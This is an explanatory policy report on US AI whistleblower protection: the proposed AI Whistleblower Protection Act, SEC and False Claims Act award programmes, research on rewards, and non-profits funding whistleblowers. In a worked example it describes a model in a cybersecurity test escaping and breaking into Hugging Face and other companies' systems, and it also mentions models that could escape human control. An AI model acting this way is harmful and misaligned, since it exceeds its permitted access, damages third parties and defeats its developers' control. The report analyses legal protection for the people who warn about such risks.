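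A worker seems to have only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, because the bill sets no separate deadline for the complaint and the airline rules that it borrows allow 90 days. The bill's longer limits apply to the court case. Gitau and colleagues list these as six years from the retaliation, or three years from when the worker learned the key facts if that is later, with a maximum of ten. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) also mentions six years. The engineer would seem to have until 30 May 2027 to complain. If she filed on that day, she could go to court from 26 November. If she relied on the six years and missed the 90 days, she might lose her claim altogether.

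### What double back pay is worth

An engineer who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for her other losses, including legal fees. Doubling the lost pay can leave her better off than if she had kept her job, so part of it is a reward. (Courts usually subtract what a worker earned elsewhere in the meantime, so someone who quickly found an equally good job would get little.)

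Double back pay also makes up for the risk of losing in court. Suppose an engineer stands to lose $500,000 in pay and $100,000 in legal costs, and has a 60% chance of winning. If winning only restored what she had lost, she would lose $240,000 on average. With double back pay, she ends up $500,000 ahead if she wins and $600,000 behind if she loses, for an average gain of $60,000. She breaks even at about a 55% chance of winning. A worker with a weak case, or one who can't afford to lose $600,000, would still be wise to keep quiet.

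These sums assume that all her pay counts, and much of the pay at AI companies is equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44–57% of it in equity. They think the bill probably lets workers recover lost vested equity, and perhaps unvested equity, but there is little case law. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages.

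The table shows how much this matters for an engineer who loses a year's salary ($280,000) and a year's shares (worth another $280,000 when the company promised them).

| Share price since the promise | Actual loss | Double back pay, salary only | Double back pay, salary and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $560,000 | $560,000 | $1.12 million |
| Tripled | $1.12 million | $560,000 | $2.24 million |
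| Up sevenfold | $2.24 million | $560,000 | $4.48 million |

If the share price hasn't changed, doubling the salary happens to replace all the lost compensation. If the price has risen sevenfold, it replaces only a quarter. Gitau and colleagues say the current remedy might cover 20–30% of the real harm, which is too pessimistic for a recent hire but plausible for someone who joined a few years before the company's value rose sharply. They propose adding equity to the definition of back pay, which seems one of the easiest improvements to make.

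### Waivers and forced arbitration

Under the bill, an employee couldn't give up these rights in a release or any other contract, and a company couldn't make her go to private arbitration before she complained to the Labor Department or sued. OpenAI's old exit papers required both a general release and arbitration, but neither would have stopped a former employee from using the bill's protections after making a protected report.

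A company could still ask people to sign such agreements. An employee who has promised never to criticise her employer may not know that part of the promise is void, and she may be unable to ask a lawyer without admitting that the promise exists. Securities regulators addressed this problem with a rule that forbids companies to impede reports to them. They can punish a company for the wording of a contract even if the contract never silenced anyone. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule for AI.

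Even that rule would not have fully solved Kokotajlo's problem, because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and the bill protects people only for what they tell the government or their own company.

### A warning before the attack on Hugging Face

Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to show the gap in existing law. Their example is worth following in more detail.

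In June 2026, an OpenAI engineer realises that a model in a cybersecurity test could get out and break into other companies' systems. Her managers tell her that the tests can't wait. She writes to a member of Congress, and OpenAI finds out and fires her. In July the model does what she predicted.

Under current federal law, she would probably lose. The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover private companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of fraud at companies with publicly traded shares, which OpenAI didn't have. She could argue that she had reported a crime, but federal hacking law mainly punishes people who break into computers on purpose, and she had warned about carelessness.

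Under the bill she has a good case. She is an employee, she told someone on the list, and the managers' reply is evidence that the company failed to respond appropriately. The danger was specific, because she could name the model and the test, and it was only weeks away. Her weakest point is that a break-in at a company that hosts AI models isn't obviously a danger to public safety, public health or national security. Her report would be stronger if it said that the model might reach a hospital or a government network, provided she had reason to believe it. She can win even if the attack never happens, because the bill's standard is what she reasonably believed in June.

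Small changes to the story can alter the result.

| Who warns, and whom they tell | Present federal law | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee tells a member of Congress | Probably no protection | Probably protected |
| OpenAI contractor tells a member of Congress | Probably no protection | Probably protected |
| OpenAI employee tells her manager before anyone else knows | Probably no protection | Unclear |
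| METR evaluator tells a member of Congress, and OpenAI ends her access | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |
| OpenAI employee tells a newspaper | No protection | No protection |

The bill also doesn't require anyone to act on the warning. The member of Congress could ask questions or hold a press conference, but couldn't order OpenAI to stop the test. The bill would have protected the engineer's job or her savings, but the attack on Hugging Face might still have happened.

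### The changes that AIWI and CARMA want

The bill's worst gap concerns outside evaluators, such as those at METR. An AI company often gives them access under a partnership without paying them, so it isn't their employer under the bill, even though they may be the first to see that it has misreported a test result. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

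Grassley has dealt with this kind of problem before. In 2010, he and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress changed the law that year to include subsidiaries. It would be better to protect AI whistleblowers before many of their cases fail.

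Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. As written, it might not protect a contractor in California who reports that a company has ignored its SB 53 safety framework, because that is a breach of state law, and SB 53 itself does not protect contractors. They also want the bill to protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal, and colleagues who help someone make a report. The current text protects a colleague who assists an official investigation, but perhaps not one who checks a whistleblower's figures before she writes to Congress.

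The proposed visa amendment may help the most people for the least money. A foreign engineer who loses her job could have to leave the country long before the Labor Department decides her complaint. Under the amendment, she could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending, if she credibly showed that the company had put her immigration status at risk in retaliation. Some people would no doubt file weak complaints to stay longer, so the requirement of a credible showing matters.

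A second proposal would presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise. California already does this for some employment claims. The presumption would help an accountant who reports a single fraud. But a safety researcher like Korbak, who raises concerns for months, would always be within 90 days of his last report, and so would an underperforming employee who files one every quarter. Employers could fairly complain that such people had become very hard to dismiss. This change seems less urgent than the others because the contributing-factor test already helps workers considerably.

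The case for temporary court orders is stronger, because a worker with no income may settle for little money before trial. The airline rules already let the Labor Department order a company to take a worker back before the hearing, but judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce such orders. A clear rule would resolve that disagreement.

The bill doesn't fine companies for retaliating. Gitau and colleagues propose penalties of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or $500 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue. They think fines have to grow with revenue to matter in an industry where companies often take in more than $5 billion a year. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to a year in prison for the managers responsible, or up to five years if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, as most AI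 safety whistleblowers would have. Five years looks excessive for firing someone, and juries might hesitate to convict.

Finally, they would protect people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This is close to the EU's rule. They call protection for going directly to the public unprecedented in the United States, which isn't quite right, since Chambers won her case after talking to a newspaper. Private employees have much less freedom, though. It seems odd that an engineer isn't allowed to mention a model that helps people make nerve gas when a police chief is allowed to tell a reporter about traffic accidents.

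### Objections from employers and senators

No AI company or senator is publicly known to have made a detailed case against the bill. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a briefing by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explained the bill to clients and advertised a conference talk by Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the House version.

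Employers could reasonably object that, because the bill covers nearly every business that uses AI, a dispute about a shop's scheduling software could end up in federal court. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, raised a similar worry about a separate bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked whether doctors would have to build one into their software for analysing prescriptions. The worry is weaker for the whistleblower bill, since a company can comply by not punishing whistleblowers, and a dispute about scheduling software would rarely involve a substantial danger to the public.

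Security is a harder issue. The bill lets an employee take her concerns to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and most of their offices have no special arrangements for guarding an AI company's secrets. If she reports that foreign spies could steal a model, her description of the weak point would itself be useful to them. A secure federal channel with technical staff would be safer, and lawmakers could create one without removing the right to go to Congress, which Sarbanes-Oxley also protects.

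### Progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, although Senator Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, describes a letter from 22 groups urging the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back the bill. A year later, Grassley was looking for other ways to advance it.

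In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also wrote that the amendment strengthens the protections by covering contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors, so the difference may be small.

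The same month, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft had its own whistleblower protections and would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Sayidali and colleagues gave the draft more qualified praise than they gave Grassley's bill.

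Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into several bills. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says frontier developers would also have to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside reviews. Neither summary mentions protection for whistleblowers.

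The two bills would work well together. The FRONTIER Act would create federal duties, so an insider who saw her company neglect one could report a breach of federal law under Grassley's bill, without arguing about how substantial the danger was. An official would also have the power to act on her warning.

California workers, including safety evaluators, would lose protections they already have if the FRONTIER Act displaced SB 53's whistleblower rules and Congress did not replace them. Trahan's office told Saxena that the act would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. MacKenzie's *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption* describes an earlier letter in which more than a dozen whistleblower groups said that Congress should not trade federal protections for a ban on state AI laws. Grassley's bill involves no such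 trade because it has no clause overriding state law. By November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure allows the Senate to approve a bill without a vote unless any senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, because the bill was still pending on 5 November, but no objector or reason is publicly known.

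*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Paul stopped the kill-switch bill, introduced by fellow Republican John Kennedy, on 16 September. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that another Republican objection stopped a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. These may well be the two bills in the roundup. Paul's reasons for opposing a kill switch are weak evidence of anyone's views on protecting whistleblowers.

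On 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating the final defence bill and hadn't settled whether it would include Grassley and Coons's amendment. Most of the public argument over AI in that bill concerned chip exports to China. If the amendment fails and the Senate doesn't pass S. 1792 separately, the proposal lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which needn't hurt the proposal, since half of the Senate bill's original sponsors were Democrats.

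Even if the bill passes, it will probably not protect the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026. It has no clause covering earlier dismissals, and American courts seldom apply new employment rights retroactively unless Congress tells them to.

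## Paying whistleblowers: US award programmes and the evidence on them

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would pay whistleblowers only if they suffer retaliation, however valuable their information. Award programmes pay for useful information, whether or not the whistleblower lost anything by reporting it. Congress created the main US programmes to address financial wrongdoing, but an AI insider can already use two of them if her company has misled investors or cheated the government.

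### How the SEC pays

The Securities and Exchange Commission launched its whistleblower programme in 2011 and made its first award in 2012. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the rules, which amount to four steps:

1. Someone gives the SEC original information about a breach of securities law. She needn't work for the company, but the information must come from her own knowledge or analysis, and she must volunteer it before the SEC asks her about the subject.
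2. The information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million.
3. She applies for an award, and the SEC decides whether her tip really contributed.
4. The SEC pays her 10–30% of the money it actually collects. If several whistleblowers helped, they share that percentage.

People who go to the press can fail at the first step. The SEC refused an award to a man known in court papers as John Doe, although it had used what he told journalists to win a case against a large company. He sent his information to the SEC only after its staff had contacted him, so his submission no longer counted as voluntary.

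When the largest possible award is no more than $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, unless the whistleblower delayed, took part in the wrongdoing or undermined the company's internal reporting. For bigger awards, it considers how useful the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It can also consider hardship she suffered, but only when choosing a percentage within the range. The money comes from a fund that the SEC fills with sanctions paid by violators, not from taxpayers.

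By September 2024 the SEC had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to National Law Review. That is about $5 million each on average, but a few enormous awards raise the figure. The yearly totals vary a lot. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives $600 million for fiscal year 2023, $255 million for 2024 and $60 million for 2025. In the year to September 2026, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, still thinks the agency has become stingier. (Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers.)

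Future awards may be smaller, because they depend on what the SEC collects. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that the sanctions the SEC obtained fell from $17.9 billion in 2025 to $1.095 billion in 2026. Even if a whistleblower had prompted every case and every company paid in full, awards at the 30% maximum would total about $330 million.

### Suing on the government's behalf

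The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government. She files the lawsuit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If it declines, she can continue alone. A company found liable pays three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15–30% of the money recovered, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

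An AI company could break this law by selling the government a model and lying about its security. The Justice Department already pursues contractors that knowingly ignore cybersecurity requirements. If a court put the government's loss at $5 million, the company would owe $15 million plus penalties, and an engineer who exposed the lie could expect at least $2.25 million.

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these lawsuits in fiscal year 2025, and settlements and judgments in such cases exceeded $5.3 billion. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Announces Record-Breaking Year for False Claim Act Cases Settlements* puts the whistleblowers' share at over $330 million. That is only about 6% of $5.3 billion, well below the usual minimum of 15%, probably because much of the money hasn't been paid yet. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the record total includes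 large judgments under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary.

### A $10 million penalty, and a disaster that never happens

Suppose an AI company tells investors it tests every model for dangerous abilities, and an engineer knows it skipped the tests on its latest model. She tells the SEC, which wins a $10 million penalty for misleading investors. The company fires her, and she loses $500,000. The table shows how her award depends on what happens next.

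| What happens | Money collected | Her award |
|---|---|---|
| She reported promptly, and the company pays in full | $10 million | $3 million |
| She waited years without a good reason | $10 million | $1–3 million |
| The company pays $1 million and then goes bankrupt | $1 million | $300,000 |
| The company never pays | $0 | $0 |
| The penalty is only $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

In the middle row, the award doesn't cover her loss. The outcome in the fourth row happened to a real whistleblower in 2025. That whistleblower had identified key witnesses and saved the SEC's staff a great deal of time, but the SEC paid no award because it had collected nothing when it decided the claim.

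Now suppose the company has told investors nothing about its tests. The engineer finds that its next model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. She tells the executives, who cancel the release but later push her out for embarrassing them. She may have saved thousands of lives, but she receives no award because the company paid no penalty.

Awards for reporting safety problems can work where Congress has first created a legal duty. American car companies must report dangerous defects, and a 2015 law offers whistleblowers 10–30% of large penalties for breaking safety rules like this one. In 2021 the road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall cars with faulty engines. AI companies have no comparable federal duty for their models.

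### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

Whistleblower awards don't help people who have waived their right to them. In July 2024 lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements with its staff. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a statement from the law firm that represented them, says the contracts blocked employees from taking concerns about AI safety to federal regulators. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports that the lawyers also said employees had to waive any right to a whistleblower award.

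The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding reports to the agency. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether they had received it. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and pointed to its recent changes to the exit papers.

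No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements had become public by December 2026. The SEC investigates in private, so it may have investigated and found too little to act on, or it may never have investigated. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the agency has given less priority to cases under this rule.

The SEC still brings some of these cases. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes one against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, whose agreements let former staff take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any money for doing so. The SEC fined Foot Locker $148,000 for 148 agreements, or $1,000 each. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed more than 1,000 offending agreements before the people who complained could receive an award. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million for making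 departing employees declare, before they could receive their deferred pay, that they hadn't filed complaints with the government. With a fine of that size, the OpenAI whistleblowers could have shared $3 million.

### Does money bring people forward?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the SEC or the companies' auditors did. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act offers a reward because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so this large gap can't all be attributed to money.

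Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos made a cleaner comparison in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). Federal appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, so a whistleblower could expect more money for a similar case in some parts of the country than in others. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits. The Justice Department also investigated the lawsuits for longer and joined a larger proportion of them, and more ended in settlements. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak cases, we would expect the government to have joined a smaller proportion.

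Awards may also deter wrongdoing at companies that nobody has reported. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied lawsuits that had recovered $1.9 billion from healthcare providers for overcharging Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans. He estimated that the lawsuits saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by discouraging similar overcharging.

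In a survey experiment called *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 American employees whether they would report misconduct. Different groups read about different legal rules, including rewards, protection from retaliation, a duty to report and a fine for staying silent. Money mattered more when the misconduct didn't bother people much, but when most people found it severe and morally offensive, offering money was unnecessary and sometimes reduced their willingness to report it. Survey answers are fairly weak evidence here, since people risk nothing by saying they would report their boss.

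Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment with real money for *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). A manager could break the rules in a way that helped the firm and hurt outsiders, and an employee could report it. In some versions the employee could earn a reward, and in some she knew that other participants would judge her decision. Rewards made reporting considerably more common and did little to weaken the effect of public judgement. The prospect of being judged encouraged employees to report when those participants understood the harm to outsiders, but discouraged them when those participants knew less about it.

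### From fraud to AI risk

Most of this evidence concerns fraud, which leaves false invoices and missing money. A court can decide whether it happened, and the amount stolen gives some idea of what the information was worth. A warning that a model may escape human control often has none of these features. The studies therefore give much stronger support to an award for exposing a faked safety test than to one for predicting a catastrophe.

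Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that a reward would matter more to some employees of an AI company than to others. An engineer who thinks the next model could kill millions of people is outraged enough to report it without one. But a colleague who sees a skipped test as a minor breach of procedure might need a reward to come forward, and he may have the better evidence.

The laboratory findings about public judgement are less encouraging. Experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so an insider can't be sure that people will understand what she was trying to prevent. Explaining the danger publicly might therefore encourage insiders to report, even without a larger award.

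The minimum penalty is another problem for AI. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, a 2017 experiment by Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg, found that a reward programme could discourage people from reporting a fraud that was too small to qualify. Thinking about money seemed to displace their moral reasons for acting. Most AI safety warnings would currently not qualify either, so a badly designed award could leave people with less reason to report a danger than if there were no award.

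Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021) provides perhaps the most relevant evidence, although it doesn't study awards. It examines changes in state unemployment benefits, which replace some of the income lost with a job. When benefits rose, employees sent the federal workplace safety regulator more complaints. They were reporting physical dangers and had not been offered a reward. This fits the earlier calculation that covering a loss can be a cheaper way to encourage reports than a large reward for success. Unemployment benefits are very small compared with an AI engineer's salary and shares, though, so a similar effect would require much more money.

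### False, late and guilty reports

Award programmes attract bad tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. It granted awards to 48 people that year and refused 275. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblower lawyers see AI causing a surge of tips, some of which may become compelling cases.

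A useless tip wastes an official's time, but it rarely hurts the company it names, because the SEC investigates before it accuses anyone. The SEC pays whistleblowers only if the case succeeds, so a false tip is unlikely to earn an award. The SEC can permanently ban people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five in 2025.

Protection that requires no proof may tempt employees to make false reports more than awards do. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider ran a laboratory experiment in which employees could easily get protection from dismissal by reporting their employer. Honest and dishonest reports both increased, and the participants playing prosecutors became less willing to act on reports. A bad employee benefits from such protection as soon as she reports, but receives an award only after someone has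 checked her claims.

The objection about delay is stronger. An insider may let a fraud grow so that the penalty grows with it. Suppose the penalty would be $2 million if she reported now and $10 million if she waited three years. Reporting now would earn her 30% of $2 million, or $600,000. If she waits and the SEC cuts her share to the minimum for delaying, she still gets 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. She risks a colleague reporting first or the company stopping, and that risk probably keeps most people from trying this. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in 2025. An AI company might release two more models while she waited, so a fixed payment that shrank every month would be safer than a share of the final penalty.

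People who took part in the wrongdoing can also collect awards. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, helped rich Americans hide money from the IRS and then told the government how the bank did it. He went to prison for his part, and in 2012 the IRS paid him $104 million. The government recovered far more than it paid him, and an innocent employee would have known much less, though many people found the award outrageous. The SEC takes a middle course by paying participants less. In 2025 it cut four awards because the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it.

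Guilt will be less of a legal problem for most AI insiders, since training a dangerous model isn't usually an offence. An engineer who personally deleted the bad test results would be more culpable. It seems right to pay her less than an uninvolved colleague, but if she were paid nothing, probably nobody would ever learn about the results.

### Skipping the company's own channels

Employers worry that awards give staff a reason to bypass internal reporting. Debevoise, which advises companies, raises this concern about a pilot programme that the Justice Department launched in 2024. The programme pays only for misconduct the department doesn't already know about, so an employee who tells her manager first may lose the money if the company reports itself before she does.

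This could do damage, because companies can usually fix a problem faster than a regulator can. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies whose staff used the internal system more had fewer lawsuits and paid less in government fines. The systems may not have caused all of this, since well-run companies might also be better at getting staff to use them.

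Awards don't seem to have stopped employees from reporting internally. About three-quarters of the company insiders who received SEC awards had raised their concerns internally first. The SEC's rules encourage this: reporting internally can raise the award percentage, and an employee who goes to the SEC within 120 days of telling her company is treated as having reported on the day she told the company. Similarly, a company that reports itself to the Justice Department within 120 days of an internal complaint can still qualify for lenient treatment, even if the whistleblower went to the department first.

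An AI programme could copy the 120-day rule but should probably shorten the period, because a company can test and release a model in that time. It should also never require an employee to tell her manager first, since she may be reporting the executives who set the release date.

### Britain's change of mind

In July 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. In their note, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, they argued that the American awards benefited only a handful of people and required a complex and costly system. They had seen no evidence that the awards had produced more or better tips. They also expected malicious reports, harm to internal reporting channels, and trouble in court if a defence lawyer could tell the jury that the main witness stood to gain a large sum. Instead, they required banks to improve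 their internal reporting and put a senior person in charge of it.

The regulators were right that awards help few people, but their claim about the evidence is much weaker now than when they made it. Dyck and his colleagues had already published the healthcare comparison by then, and later work on the False Claims Act contradicts the claim more directly.

But other British agencies have since become more supportive of paying informants. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. The Serious Fraud Office has called for payments in its own cases. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced an American-style scheme that pays informants 15–30% of the extra tax collected if their information helps recover at least £1.5 million. None of these schemes pays for warnings about dangerous AI, but Britain no longer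 has a general objection to paying informants.

### Does payment reduce moral credit?

Philosophers disagree about how much motives matter. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper's conduct had no moral worth, since he acted from self-interest. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing even if he hopes to be paid for it, though Mill agreed that motives affect what we think of the rescuer.

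Mill's distinction settles most of the question. A paid warning can be as right and as useful as a free one, so the public should be equally glad of it. However, people earn moral credit for acting well at some personal sacrifice, and someone who reported a danger purely to get rich deserves little of it. Most people's motives are mixed, so the useful test is whether the whistleblower would have spoken up without the award. We can sometimes find out. If she warned her managers for months before a lawyer told her that awards existed, the money wasn't her reason for starting.

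An award can also be smaller than the loss. If an engineer gives up $2 million in shares and receives a $600,000 award, she has still sacrificed $1.4 million. She deserves about as much credit as someone who lost $1.4 million and received nothing.

The harder case is a whistleblower who ends up rich. Suppose the engineer who lost $500,000 had thought she had a 15% chance of a $3 million award, which is about the proportion of decided claims the SEC granted in 2025. The award was worth $450,000 to her on average, so she expected to lose $50,000 and had an 85% chance of losing the whole $500,000. If she wins, she is $2.5 million better off. If credit depends on what people expected when they acted, winning shouldn't reduce hers, even though newspapers will report only the $3 million.

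Paying some people might weaken the motives of others, an effect psychologists and economists call crowding out. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described sending Israeli school pupils out to collect money for charity. Pupils promised 1% of what they collected raised less than unpaid ones. Those promised 10% raised more than the 1% group, but no more than the unpaid pupils. Butler and his colleagues found hardly any crowding out among whistleblowers, perhaps because whistleblowers had much more to lose than the pupils did. Still, a token award of $5,000 for risking a career at an AI company might insult people more than it encouraged them.

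Payment makes motives harder for outsiders to judge. Coxon's loss of his Anthropic shares was good evidence that he meant what he said, but it would have been much weaker evidence if he had stood to collect a few million dollars. Motives matter more for a forecast that nobody can check than for a claim that a test was faked, which investigators can check against documents. This is another reason to limit awards to verifiable claims.

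Whistleblowers can refuse an award. In 2016 Eric Ben-Artzi, who had reported false accounting at Deutsche Bank, turned down his $8.25 million share of an SEC award. He objected that the bank's shareholders were paying the fine while the executives responsible kept their bonuses. Refusing probably improved his reputation, but it is unreasonable to expect someone who has lost her career to refuse.

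### Awards for AI, with and without fines

The existing proposals for AI whistleblower awards would pay them out of penalties. Menin's bill in New York City would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay. In Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give them 10–30% of the fines for smuggling advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The act would help someone at a chip distributor more than a safety researcher.

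California could add awards to SB 53, but they would be modest. The law's largest penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% award for one violation would be at most $300,000, less than many AI engineers would lose by speaking up. The European Union, by contrast, can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Even 10% of that fine would be $150 million, so any European award would need a cap.

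None of this helps the engineer whose warning stops a legal but dangerous release. A government would have to pay her with money that doesn't come from a fine. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme can already use money from Congress to pay for information that prevents a terrorist attack. Britain's competition authority pays informants from its own budget and considers the risk they took as well as the value of their information.

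Congress could fund an AI award in the same way, or through a levy on AI developers. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.01% levy would raise $10 million a year, enough for ten awards of $1 million. The companies that create the danger would then pay for the awards. They would object that careful developers were paying for careless ones, as careful drivers do when they buy insurance.

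Setting the amount would be harder than raising the money. Nobody can measure the harm from a disaster that didn't happen, so the award can't be a percentage of it. Software companies have a smaller version of this problem when they pay outsiders for finding security flaws, and they usually solve it by grading how serious each flaw is. Independent experts with access to the model could do the same for AI. A confirmed report that an important safeguard had failed might earn $250,000, and a confirmed report that the model could help with mass murder might earn $2 million. The programme would have to refuse anyone who had created the flaw in order to report it, and it would sometimes pay for reports of flaws that would never have led to a disaster.

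## Organisations that advise, defend and fund people who speak out

A few non-profits help people who warn about AI safety find out whether their worry is justified, what they can legally say, and who will pay the lawyer. People need this help long before they could receive any SEC whistleblower award. Those who win one may wait years for the money, and most people who warn about AI safety would never qualify.

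### What each organisation offers

AIWI, the Berlin non-profit, connects insiders with technical experts, lawyers and sources of money. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* lists three organisations that had funds for AI cases in November 2025. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) runs the only one of these funds devoted to AI safety. Psst supports people across the technology industry, and the Signals Network, which started in 2017, also helps whistleblowers in healthcare, in government and at other companies.

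| | LASST | Psst | Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it helps | US legal issues only | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Who qualifies | Whistleblowers and their supporters, including relatives and journalists | Whistleblowers | Whistleblowers |
| Fees of outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Other legal costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy, security, and living costs during a case | No | Yes | Yes |
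| Media training and help changing careers | No | Yes | Yes |

All three also give free legal advice, will first talk to people anonymously, and can pay for future expenses. They may refuse any case. An applicant can get support from more than one of them. For example, LASST could pay her lawyer while the Signals Network pays her therapist.

AIWI's directory omits how much money the funds hold and who donated it, which an insider would want to know before risking her job. It lists the usual legal fees in a retaliation case as $20,000–200,000, so a fund with $1 million could pay for between five and fifty cases.

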